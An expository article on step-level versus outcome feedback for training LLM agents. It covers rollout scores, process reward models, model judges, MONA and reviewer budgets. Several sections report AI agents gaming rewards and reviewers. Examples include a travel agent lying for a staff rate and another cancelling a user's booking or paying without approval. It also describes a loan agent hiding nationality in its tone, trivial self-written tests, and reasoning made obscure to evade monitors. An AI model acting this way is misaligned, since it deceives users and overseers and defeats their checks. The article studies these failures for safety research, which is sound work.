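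Files and databases can also preserve an early mistake. In Hu and colleagues' example, the agent invented subscription charges that remained in its draft post, so a judge who checked the post against the billing records would have found the mistake. A mistake in something the agent soon discards, such as a badly worded search, is less likely to leave a trace in the result.

A reward model can infer more about early steps from a final judgement if it can observe intermediate states, especially ones that recur. For example, two customer-service conversations may share no sentences but leave the same records in the database. A reward model that recognises this shared state can combine the results of both attempts instead of treating each conversation as unique. But the database may omit something that matters, such as a promise the agent made to the customer.

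Resets allow a developer to return to an earlier state and try a different step from there. The attempts then share the same earlier steps, though the step being tested is still just as far from the final result. Resets can also improve coverage, because attempts can start from situations that the policy seldom reaches on its own. A developer can easily reset a simulated company database, but not a real airline's booking system.

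## Step scores made without human step labels

If a developer can restore an agent to an earlier state, a program can estimate the value of a step by running the agent from there several times and counting the successes. Developers can also get automatic step scores from the probabilities that a trained model assigns to its own actions, or from a second model's judgments of the recorded trajectory.

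### Labelling a step by what happens next

Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method by Wang and colleagues, brought the first idea to mathematics. After each step of a solution, a language model finishes the problem K times, and a program compares the answers with the known one. Each continuation is a rollout, and the step's score is the share of rollouts that succeed:

score of step t = successful rollouts after step t / K

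A cruder version gives a step a score of 1 if any rollout from it succeeds and 0 otherwise. This is very lenient. If a wrong step cuts an agent's chance of success from 90% to 30%, it still has a 94% chance of scoring 1 with eight rollouts, because only one of them has to succeed.

Setlur and colleagues argued in 2025 that a step's score should be the change in the share of rollouts that succeed, because the share itself also reflects everything that happened before the step. In the Lisbon booking, suppose seven of eight rollouts started before the agent misreads the hotel's price stay within the budget, and none started afterwards do. The misreading would then score minus seven-eighths.

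| Step | Successful rollouts after it | Share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: searches for hotels | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 4: misreads the price | 0 of 8 | 0 | −0.88 |
| 7: buys the flights | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8: reports the wrong total | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Scoring by the share gives the sound flight purchase the worst possible score, whereas scoring by the change penalizes only step 4. But scoring by the change also gives the false report at step 8 a neutral score. Once a trajectory is bound to fail, further mistakes can't lower its chance of success, so rollouts don't detect them.

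The scores also depend on which model continues from each step. A very weak model fails after every step and a very strong one recovers from every mistake, so neither separates good steps from bad. Setlur and colleagues therefore ran the rollouts with a different model from the one they were training.

Scores based on few rollouts are noisy. When the true chance of success is 50%, the share of successes in eight rollouts has a standard error of 18 percentage points, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of 25 points. Measuring a change of 10 points with a standard error of 5 would take about 200 rollouts for each share.

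### What rollouts cost on a long task

After step t of a trajectory with T steps, a rollout of the same total length has T − t steps left to run. Labelling every step therefore takes

K × T × (T − 1) / 2

further agent steps. For the eight-step booking and K = 8, that is 224. For a 156-step trajectory it is 96,720, as much work as 620 complete trajectories, and at ten seconds per step it would keep one agent busy for 11 days. A person could label the same trajectory in 2.6 hours. Many agents can run in parallel, so a developer may still prefer the rollouts, but the cost grows with the square of the length and doubling T roughly quadruples it.

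A developer who only wants to find where the trajectory became hopeless can use binary search, testing the midpoint and then repeatedly testing the midpoint of the half that contains the drop in the chance of success. This requires testing about eight points instead of 156. It works only if the chance of success drops once and stays down, which isn't the case for agents that repair their mistakes.

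The larger obstacle is that rollouts have real effects. In the Lisbon booking, rollouts from each of the first six steps would buy the flights. With eight rollouts per step, labelling one trip would mean buying 48 return tickets for about €10,000. The airline's booking system also can't be reset between attempts, so rollouts are better suited to games, simulated companies and code repositories.

### Two ways to avoid the extra runs

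Two 2025 papers, which both call their method AgentPRM, get step scores from complete attempts instead of restarting the agent at every step. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025), the agent attempts each task several times from the start. A program groups the attempts in which the agent took the same action after the same history, and the action's score is their average result. If four attempts begin by opening the fridge and three succeed, opening the fridge scores 0.75, ignoring a discount for the time success takes.

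The scores are less reliable for later steps because attempts soon diverge. If a history occurs only once, the score for its next step comes from the result of a single attempt, which is no better than trajectory-level feedback. When Choudhury tried training on comparisons between different actions in the same situation, far fewer situations were usable because most had occurred only once. A reward model can still generalise from similar steps, as in return decomposition.

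Choudhury tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores with a limit of 30 steps. The policy and the reward model were both 3-billion-parameter language models. Over three rounds of 10,000 attempts, the policy's success rate on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8% and 88.1%. Using the reward model to choose among 16 candidates for each action raised the rate to 91.0%.

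The policy also learned to exploit the reward model. In one run, success peaked at 82% and fell to 70% while the learned step scores on held-out tasks kept rising. Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree when this happened, but all their scores rose together, and the problem was visible only in the game's own record of success.

That record isn't always available, so Choudhury also tried learning step scores from 10,000 demonstrations by an expert agent. The reward model learned to tell the expert's steps from the policy's, without seeing any results. After two rounds the policy reached 86.6%, compared with 63.4% for a model that only imitated the demonstrations. The expert was another language model, so for tasks that no model does well yet, people would have to supply the demonstrations.

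*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to predict the chance of success after each step. It uses temporal-difference learning, in which later predictions correct earlier ones. If the model predicts 0.8 after one step and 0.3 after the next, training lowers the first prediction. The real result corrects the prediction for the last step. The model also learns to match the changes in the chance of success between neighbouring steps, and removing that part of the training made its scores less useful.

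They compared this with labels from 16 rollouts per step. The scores below come from best-of-64 selection with a 3-billion-parameter model:

| Task | Tokens needed for rollout labels, relative to temporal differences | Score with rollout labels | Score with temporal differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, simulated online shopping | 1.9 times | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| BabyAI, moving objects in a grid world | 2.8 times | 93.1 | 94.4 |
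| GSM8K, school mathematics | 1.5 times | 65.0 | 74.7 |

The savings look small because the tasks are short, with at most six rounds in WebShop and 20 in BabyAI. The temporal-difference method used 16 complete attempts per task, while the rollout method used one attempt plus 16 rollouts from each of its steps. By the formula above, with the same design on a 156-step task, the rollout method would need about 78 times as many agent steps as the temporal-difference method.

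The cheaper labels might no longer be good at that length. Xi and colleagues' setting reduces the direct influence of the final result by 5% for each step between it and the step being labelled. The first step therefore gets at most 38% of that influence in a 20-step trajectory, and less than 0.04% in a 156-step one. Over many rounds of training, the result can still affect the labels of early steps through the predictions for the steps in between, but so can errors in those predictions.

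Xi and colleagues also assume that an action always has the same effect in the same situation. When that isn't true, a change in the predicted chance of success can reflect luck. If an airline's website goes down just after a sensible search, the predicted chance falls and the search gets a low score.

### Scores from the policy's own probabilities

Reinforcement learning leaves a trace of what it rewarded in the difference between the model before and after training. An action that training made more likely probably led to higher rewards than the alternatives. The score uses the same log-ratio as the return decomposition that Xia and colleagues tested:

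β log(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s))

Here π is the trained policy and π₀ is the reference model from which training started. With β at 1, an action whose probability rose from 10% to 40% scores 1.39, and one that fell from 20% to 5% scores −1.39. Xia and colleagues had to train a model specifically to get these scores. Oh and colleagues get them without any training by using pairs of released models, such as Qwen3.5-9B and its base version.

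Earlier work treated this number as the reward for the step itself, an implicit process reward. The reasoning starts from how reinforcement learning usually works for language models. Training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Write V(s) for the best total that a policy can expect from situation s under this rule, and Q(s, a) for the total if it first takes action a. The best policy then satisfies

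β log(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the advantage of the action, or how much better it is than what the policy could expect before choosing. Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward r plus the expected value of the next situation s′, the same number also equals

r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

In mathematical problem solving, the next situation is the existing text plus one line, so E[V(s′)] is V(s′). When the scores are added along a trajectory, every V after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The total is the trajectory's reward minus V(s₀), the value of the starting point. Attempts at the same task share a starting point, so their totals rank them in the same order as their rewards.

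The cancellation fails when the environment is random. Suppose an agent has only one sensible action, calling a flight search. Half the time the search works and the task succeeds, for a reward of 1. Otherwise the service is down, and the reward is 0. Training has nothing to improve, so the action's probability doesn't change and its score is 0 either way. Since V(s₀) is 0.5, the implicit-reward formula gives 0.5 for both the successful and the failed attempt.

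If the score is interpreted as an advantage, though, 0 is correct in both cases, because the agent did the same thing and had no better option. Q averages over everything the environment might do, so luck doesn't affect the score. Oh et al. call this interpretation the progress advantage and prove that it holds in random environments if the trained policy is optimal under the training rule.

A score that ignores luck works well for judging actions but less well for predicting results. Oh and colleagues trained agents on two puzzle games for which they knew the exact reference model, then used the scores to pick one of 128 attempts. In Sokoban, where moves always have the intended effect, this method selected a successful attempt for every puzzle. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, it did better than chance but fell well short of the best possible choice.

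### How well progress advantage works

Oh and colleagues used the scores to choose among eight attempts on four agent benchmarks. The results for Qwen3.5-9B are success rates in percent:

| Benchmark | One attempt, always the likeliest word | Average of the eight | Chosen by progress advantage | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, calling software tools | 42.5 | 38.5 | 42.5 | 48.0 |
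| WebShop | 21.0 | 26.4 | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| AgentDojo, general tasks with tools | 94.8 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| τ²-bench, airline customer service | 60.0 | 64.8 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| Average | 54.6 | 54.7 | 62.1 | 67.5 |

The best separately trained reward model in the comparison averaged 54.9%, barely better than picking at random. Progress advantage closed more than half the gap between a random pick and a perfect one. On BFCL and AgentDojo, however, a single attempt generated without random sampling would have done as well or better with an eighth of the compute.

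They also tested whether the scores find the decisive error on Who&When by picking the lowest-scoring step. On the subset from hand-built agent systems, this came close to the accuracy of AgenTracer, a model trained for that task, though neither was very accurate.

Progress advantage and Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, were compared on how often they scored a successful customer-service attempt higher than a failed one, where chance gives 50%. On airline tasks, progress advantage reached 72% to 87% across four agent models, while Claude reached 52% to 73%. On retail tasks, Claude did better for three of the four models, with Claude reaching up to 90% and progress advantage no more than 72%.

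These scores favor whatever the original training rewarded. If it rewarded confident reports, a confident but false "booked for €350" will score well. A trained model that often mistakes nightly prices for totals may also give that mistake a high probability, so the mistake will not stand out in its scores. Using a different model as the scorer can help with such errors. Oh and colleagues used the small Gemma4-4B to score airline attempts by two Qwen models, with results of 75% and 73%.

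The method needs exact probabilities from both models, which rules out many commercial systems. Developers rarely publish the model that reinforcement learning started from, so Oh and colleagues mostly used earlier base versions as stand-ins. In the Sokoban test, the stand-in improved on a random choice by only 4.1 points. Oh and colleagues also had to decide how to combine token scores. Averaging within each step and then taking the worst step's score worked well for choosing attempts, while other combinations worked better for predicting success. They picked the best combination for each task, which requires known results, but a single fixed combination still beat the other methods.

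### Asking a model to judge each step

A model judge reads the record of a trajectory and grades its steps, as a person would. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests how often such judges agree with people, using 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 human-labelled steps. Five models produced the trajectories on 200 tasks, which included answering questions, searching the web, calling tools and serving customers. Two people with computer-science degrees labelled each trajectory independently and then resolved their disagreements.

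A step got +1 if it was correct and moved the task forward, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. A failed web request to a valid address would get 0, because the agent couldn't have known it would fail. Once the agent made a mistake, every later step that depended on it also got −1 until the agent corrected it. Under this rule, step 5 of the Lisbon booking, which correctly adds up a wrong price, gets −1.

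| Judge | Steps labelled as people did | First error found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning (best open model in the test's small-model group) | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3% | 40.2% |

According to the benchmark's statistics, about 63% of the human labels were +1, so a judge that approved every step would have beaten Llama 3.1 8B and come close to the Qwen model. The first-error figures also include error-free trajectories, which count as correct if the judge finds no error. The best commercial judge and the best model in Fan and colleagues' group of open models both leaned towards approval. They did worst on neutral steps, often marking them as good. It may not be clear whether a search was useful until later, when the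 agent either uses what it found or doesn't.

Most of these trajectories had fewer than 16 steps. On LongRCA Bench, where trajectories average 156 steps, accuracy at identifying the original error was 24.1%. The judges in AgentProcessBench date from around the start of 2026, and developers have released stronger models since, so its results don't show what the best judges can do today.

The human labels are slightly uncertain. The labellers had seen suggestions from three language models, and when a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without those suggestions, 84% of its labels matched the originals. The first two labellers had agreed with each other 89% of the time. A judge that matches 82% of the labels is therefore, on average, not far behind a second person on single steps, though finding the first error remains clearly harder.

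Imperfect step labels can still help choose among attempts. On GAIA questions, the share of right answers rose from 56.6% to 64.2% when a judge first selected the attempts it rated as successful and then favored those with better steps. The percentages fit a set of 53 questions, so the gain amounts to four more right answers.

### A small judge that follows the agent

Large judges are too slow and costly to run on every step of every agent, so *FLARE* uses a large model in advance to create training data for a 4-billion-parameter model. The large model reviews coding agents' finished trajectories with all the available evidence, including the correct repair and the tests that failed. It traces each failure back to its origin and gives every step a risk level, an error type from a fixed list of 16, and an explanation. *FLARE* then rewrites the explanations so that they use only what the agent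 could have known at that step.

The pipeline also uses rollouts. It inserts errors into successful trajectories, restarts the agent from each error several times, and marks an error as critical if the agent seldom recovers. This is practical with code repositories because a program can restore them exactly.

While the agent works, the small judge checks each completed step. If it finds a critical error, the agent reads the explanation and rewrites its next action. On tasks that four coding models had failed at first, one guided attempt succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.8% for one fresh attempt and 13.7% for the best of five. The guided agent wrote about 12,500 tokens and the five retries about 66,700, but the first figure leaves out the judge's tokens and the second includes the original failed attempt.

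The judge helped most when the agent had skipped a check or looked in the wrong files. It helped less when the agent misused a software library or drifted from its goal, where knowing that something was wrong didn't enable the agent to fix it. The judge may also miss types of error that aren't on the list.

Its scores also helped in training, where adding them to the pass-or-fail reward raised a policy's average success on four coding benchmarks from 37.8% to 41.2%. However, the training averaged all the step scores of a trajectory into one number and gave every step the same credit. The improvement therefore came from ranking whole attempts more finely, and the policy still had no direct information about which step was wrong.

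### One question per step

*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng et al., 2026) gives each step its own credit using a decision model, which answers yes-or-no questions with a probability and writes no text. The question for each step is whether it made progress towards completing the task, and a few sentences after the question explain what counts as progress. The model, Jev 1.13, had no special training for this.

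If p is the probability of "yes" for a step, the step's credit is

c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation over all steps in eight attempts at the same task. Training adds this credit, multiplied by a weight, to the uniform credit from GRPO. A step with a p of 0.45 in a group with an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.2 gets +1.5, even if the whole attempt failed.

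That matters most early in training. GRPO gets no training signal from a task when every attempt at it fails, which happened in 9 of the first 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of the first 16 on WebShop. With the step credit, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 66.3% to 90.0% in familiar rooms and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new ones. On WebShop it rose from 59.1% to 72.2%.

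The scoring cost about $19 per ALFWorld training run, or roughly 4 cents per thousand steps. At that rate, scoring the 1.56 million steps in 10,000 trajectories of 156 steps would cost about $61, compared with $520,000 for one human label per step at $20 an hour. Scoring steps in office work or programming would cost more because they contain much more text than ALFWorld's, but even a hundredfold increase, to about $6,100, would be far below the cost of human labels.

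On WebShop, the scores at first trained the agent to search more and buy less. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average and searches 0.46. Each score was reasonable on its own, but the formula compared it with an average that covered both kinds of action. In a trial run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 in 128 attempts within three rounds. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches.

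A simple rule used in place of the decision model did much worse. The rule gave a score of 1 to any valid action that had an effect and wasn't a repeat. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule. Its success rate after 60 rounds was 11%, compared with 37% for plain GRPO.

More specific rules can work. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a list of conditions for each type of task before training starts. Some conditions cover finding relevant information, others cover completing a required part of the task, and a third group penalises actions that the environment can't carry out. An attempt receives part of the reward only the first time it meets a condition, which removes much of the incentive to repeat a flight search just to score points. *TRCA* doesn't use a judge during training. With a 7-billion-parameter model,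 it improved WebShop scores by 6.0% to 12.6% over competing methods.

The title of the decision-model paper goes further than its evidence. The policy was small, and attempts ended after at most 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. The decision model also knows how an attempt ended when it scores the steps. That is fine for training, but a monitor doesn't have this information while the agent is still running. Fan and colleagues used four benchmarks that mark where errors occur, including Who&When, to compare costs with an ordinary model judge, but they don't report accuracy on them. The main evidence that the scores are right is therefore that agents trained on them did better.

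### Testing the scores against people

Step scores still need a direct test even when training results improve. In Choudhury's experiment, the scores rose while success fell, and the drop was visible only because the game records its own results. When no program can check the results, a person has to provide something to compare the scores against.

Checking a judge against human labels takes far fewer labels than training on human judgements. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of steps, 600 randomly chosen human labels measure that agreement to within about three percentage points. The same 600 are enough whether the judge scores ten thousand steps or ten million. At a minute per step, they take 10 hours, compared with 26,000 hours to label every step of 10,000 long trajectories once. In *FLARE*, three software engineers and a language model checked a similar number of diagnoses, 608,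 and found the wrong risk level in 6% of them. Of the 163 steps marked critical, 9% should not have been.

Steps from the same trajectory tend to resemble each other, so the 600 steps should come from many trajectories. Testing whether a judge finds the first error takes longer, because the person has to read whole trajectories. Reading 200 trajectories at 35 minutes each takes about 117 hours, and a sample of that size is enough to measure an accuracy of 66% to within about seven points.

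A modest set of labels can also improve a judge. Fan, Ye and colleagues trained one on 800 of AgentProcessBench's trajectories, and its agreement with people on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Those 200 came from the same kinds of tasks as the training set, so a developer whose agent gets new tools or tasks would need new labels to check whether the judge still agrees with people.

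## What a judgement of the result does not see

Many automatic step scores, including those from rollouts, rate a step by whether it makes success more likely. But an agent can succeed by means its user would never accept, and these scores then reward the unacceptable steps. This is the main safety reason for wanting feedback on the steps themselves.

### Good results by bad means

Suppose four agents book the Lisbon trip and all keep it under €700.

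| The booking | How the agent got there |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hotel, €590 in total | Side effect: it cancelled another of the user's reservations to free up credit on the card |
| Cheaper hotel, €590 in total | Broken rule: it paid for the flights without asking, although the user wanted to approve every payment |
| Cheaper hotel, €590 in total | Lucky error: it took €95 as the price of the whole stay, and the real price happened to fit the budget too |
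| Better-rated hotel, €650 in total | Deceptive shortcut: it told the hotel that the user worked there and got a staff rate of €110 a night |

Someone who checks only the bookings would pass all four trajectories and would probably like the last one best. Reading each one in full would let them fail all four, even if they gave only one verdict on each. Trajectory-level feedback can therefore cover how the agent reached the result as well as the result itself, but it saves less time when someone has to read every step.

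Judging only results can make bad methods more common. Suppose a developer uses GRPO and the agent makes eight attempts at the booking. It falsely claims the staff rate in two attempts, and both succeed. Three of the six honest attempts succeed. GRPO's formula gives each success a credit of +0.77 and each failure −1.29. The dishonest attempts average +0.77 and the honest ones −0.26, so training makes the lie more likely.

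More verdicts of the same kind would not correct this. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved a limit on the number of judgements needed to learn the scores that reviewers give. Those scores include no penalty for the lie if no reviewer notices it.

Successful attempts often contain bad steps. In AgentProcessBench, by Fan and colleagues, human labellers judged the steps of successful trajectories and marked as wrong or harmful 3.8% in tool calling, 8.0% in customer service, 12.4% on GAIA's research questions and 14.0% on questions that the agent answered from Wikipedia. Successful customer-service trajectories averaged 12.6 steps, so they contained about one bad step each on average. Many of the bad steps probably did no lasting harm, and the labellers also marked the steps that depended on a mistake as bad, so one mistake can count several times.

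*AgentRewardBench* (2025) assesses how an agent reached its result without requiring a label on every step. Experts reviewed more than 1,300 trajectories of agents using websites and recorded whether each one succeeded, whether it had unintended side effects and whether it included needless repetition. Each trajectory therefore needs only three answers, regardless of its length. Because the answers are separate, reviewers also don't have to decide whether a trip within budget makes up for a cancelled reservation.

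The same labels showed that automatic, rule-based checks of results had the opposite fault. These checks tended to reject many trajectories that the experts considered valid, which made some agents look less successful than they were. A program that checks only the result can therefore reject an honest booking that took an unexpected form, as well as pass a dishonest one.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

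Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured this problem in mathematics in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, an early comparison of feedback on results and on steps. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. The outcome-based version learned from whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer, while the process-based version learned to imitate full solutions written by people.

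Each model then made 96 attempts at every problem. The final answer was either the most common one or one chosen using a reward model's scores for the attempts. For each model, people also checked every step of 200 solutions that had the right final answer.

| Training of the model | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
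| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

In the first two rows, the models got nearly the same number of answers right, but the model trained on final answers reached more of them through faulty reasoning. One of its solutions stated that there are "2 days in a day" and still arrived at the correct number of face masks, so someone marking only the answers would have found nothing wrong with it.

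The size of the gap is uncertain because the people checking the steps often disagreed. If a step counts as faulty only when both checkers say so, the rates in the first two rows are 7.9% and 4.8%. If one checker is enough, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%. Those two rows also compare learning from final answers with learning from human-written solutions, not from marks on the model's own steps. Only the process reward model learned from such marks, which covered 1,560 solutions.

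The outcome reward model still learned a lot about steps from results. Its scores agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. When Uesato and colleagues trained a policy with such a reward model, 5.5% of its correct answers came from faulty reasoning, compared with 12.4% for a policy trained directly on final answers.

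Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other kinds of work. A wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model that learns to predict right answers also learns to recognise sound steps. But the false claim to the hotel makes success more likely, so a reward model trained on results would learn to score it highly.

### Rewarding a step without waiting for the result

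Uesato and colleagues also describe a hypothetical assistant that a developer trains to maximise its user's total satisfaction over many conversations. The assistant could steer the user towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. If the developer instead rewards each action only according to the user's opinion of it, the steering brings no extra reward, because satisfaction in later conversations doesn't count towards earlier actions.

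*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned this argument into a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". After each step, an overseer scores how useful the step seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what the agent does next. Training then makes the step more or less likely based only on that score and any immediate reward, not on later rewards.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from the current step to the end of the task, sometimes giving distant ones less weight. If rₜ is the immediate reward at step t and aₜ is the overseer's approval, the credit for the step is

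ordinary reinforcement learning: rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T  
MONA: rₜ + aₜ

Step-level feedback alone doesn't make this change. Suppose a reviewer scores the travel agent's summary of the hotel's offer and later scores the payment by checking it against that summary. If the agent leaves the number of nights out of the summary, the summary scores a little lower, but the expensive hotel looks affordable and the payment scores higher.

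| Summary | Score for the summary | Score for the payment | Summary's credit in ordinary training | Summary's credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Leaves out the number of nights | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training favours the misleading summary even though the reviewer scored both steps. MONA favours the complete one without needing the reviewer to recognise the trick. Farquhar and colleagues call such a trick multi-step reward hacking because it needs at least two steps that only work together.

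They tested the method on simulated loan applications, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The agent first had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A second model read the summary and penalised any reference to nationality. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1.

The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

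The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4, with almost no penalties. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and left everything else unchanged, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent, which had received the same rewards for the same steps, scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change its score.

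The penalty doesn't fully explain why the ordinary agent hid the information. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the agent still conveyed nationality by tone. They suggest that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

MONA's lower score was intended here, since the missing reward came from discrimination. In a programming experiment, where agents wrote their own tests and then code to pass them, the MONA agent also earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. When asked for a program to sort a list, the ordinary agent wrote ten copies of a test with a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged.

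In other tasks MONA would reduce performance, because an agent trained with it has no incentive to learn a good plan that its overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and experts at first took for a blunder. In early 2025 the researchers considered MONA probably unnecessary for existing systems. They recommended it mainly for cases where a developer can't accept even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to find them all.

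### Who gives the approval

MONA needs an approval at every step, which brings back the cost of step-level feedback. In the earlier example of policy training, one pass through a thousand tasks produced 512,000 steps. At a minute each, approving them would take people about 8,500 hours and cost $171,000 at $20 an hour. Treating eight actions as one step would reduce the approvals to 64,000, but each would take longer, and the agent could carry out a whole trick within one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

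A trained model can give the approvals instead, as a fixed language model did in both experiments above. Part of MONA's protection remains, because a step still gets no credit for later rewards. But the agent learns the plans that the model scores highly, whether or not a person would understand them. If the model overrates a type of step, the agent can exploit that error in a single action, and MONA does not prevent this.

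The remaining protection also depends on how the model produces its scores. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the language model made a decision from each summary, and the approval depended on whether that decision was correct. This put the result back into the reward for the first step, and the agent again learned to convey nationality by tone, because the fixed copy responded to tone.

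This rules out much of the cheap feedback a developer might want to use. Farquhar and colleagues specifically exclude step scores from rollouts, such as Math-Shepherd's. Scores from temporal-difference learning also depend on results, as do those from a judge that knows how the attempt ended. Even human labels can depend on the result, as in LongRCA Bench, whose labellers read to the end of a trajectory before deciding which error mattered.

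Predicting rewards more accurately doesn't necessarily make an overseer safer. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a prediction market that estimates how well each loan summary will work. Traders might notice the hint about nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would work. Approval has to reflect whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not whether it will score well.

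A reward model could learn this from people who judge each step without seeing what came next, but it would also have to recognise dangerous steps. *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a different benchmark from AgentRewardBench, asked models from 2024 to choose the better of two responses. On web tasks with pop-ups designed to lure an agent into an unsafe action, GPT-4o chose correctly 17.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The benchmark excludes easy pairs, and today's models are much stronger, so these figures are mainly a reason to test an approval model on safety separately.

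### How an agent can game the reviewer

Any reviewer who misses some violations leaves an incentive to commit them. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn rewards for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If g is the expected gain in mission reward from breaking a rule, p the chance of detection and L the penalty, breaking the rule pays when

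g > p × L

Suppose the false claim to the hotel raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%, so g is 0.4. With a 30% chance of detection and a penalty of 2, the expected penalty is 0.6, which is more than the agent gains by lying. If the agent learns to word the claim so that the monitor catches only 10% of cases, the expected penalty falls to 0.2 and lying becomes the better strategy. The developer can raise the penalty or improve the monitor, but further training may then teach the agent to hide the claim better.

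Baum concludes that more training can make such an agent less safe. Training it separately to follow rules may not be enough, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules in only one of them. Baum argues from incentives and doesn't estimate how often real agents behave this way. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

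Reviewing steps instead of results raises p, since a reviewer can notice the false claim itself. It also gives the agent more judgements to influence. Training an agent on a reviewer's approval of each step teaches it to take steps that look good to that reviewer, whether or not they are good.

### Judging actions and judging written reasoning

An agent can avoid a penalty on the reasoning it wrote before an action just by writing something else, but to avoid a penalty on the action itself, it has to act differently or disguise what it did.

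*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google saw the effect by accident in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Someone who monitored only the wording would have thought the problem was shrinking. If shortcuts increased in line with those signs, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

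The run was small and was not part of any released model. But in a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, such wording stayed roughly constant, which supports the explanation that the penalty had suppressed it. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The reasoning is still worth reading. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that monitoring a model's reasoning can reveal far more reward hacking than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. But the reasoning isn't a complete record of the model's thinking, even when training doesn't penalise it, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) points out.

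Mathematics is a special case because the written steps are part of the product. A student who asks for a solution needs correct steps, so a developer has good reason to reward correct steps. Someone who uses an agent to book travel needs the right booking, made by acceptable means, and may never read the agent's reasoning.

Human step labels can unintentionally penalise honest reasoning. Suppose two agents guess a hotel's price, and only one writes that the page didn't load and that it will assume €95. A labeller who reads this may fail that agent and pass the other. A reward model trained on those labels would learn to give higher scores to guesses that the agent doesn't admit.

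A developer can avoid this by hiding the reasoning from the labellers whose labels become rewards, and having other people read it only to look for problems. The labellers must then check the hotel's page or the tool's output to find out whether the price was a guess, which makes each judgement slower. The second group of readers also adds to the cost.

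## Dividing a fixed budget of human judgements

A developer with 500 hours of reviewers' time can have people judge a few trajectories step by step or give quick verdicts on many. Reading a trajectory closely can expose a lie that a check of the result would miss.

### What a partial review costs

For n trajectories, the human time needed is

cost = n × (c + k × m)

where c is the time a reviewer spends reading a trajectory's context, k is the number of steps they judge, and m is the time each judgement takes once they have read the context.

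Most of the cost estimates so far assume one minute per step, which covers both reading and judging. If reading takes 45 seconds of that and judging takes 15, a full review of a 156-step trajectory takes 156 minutes, with 117 spent on reading and 39 on judging.

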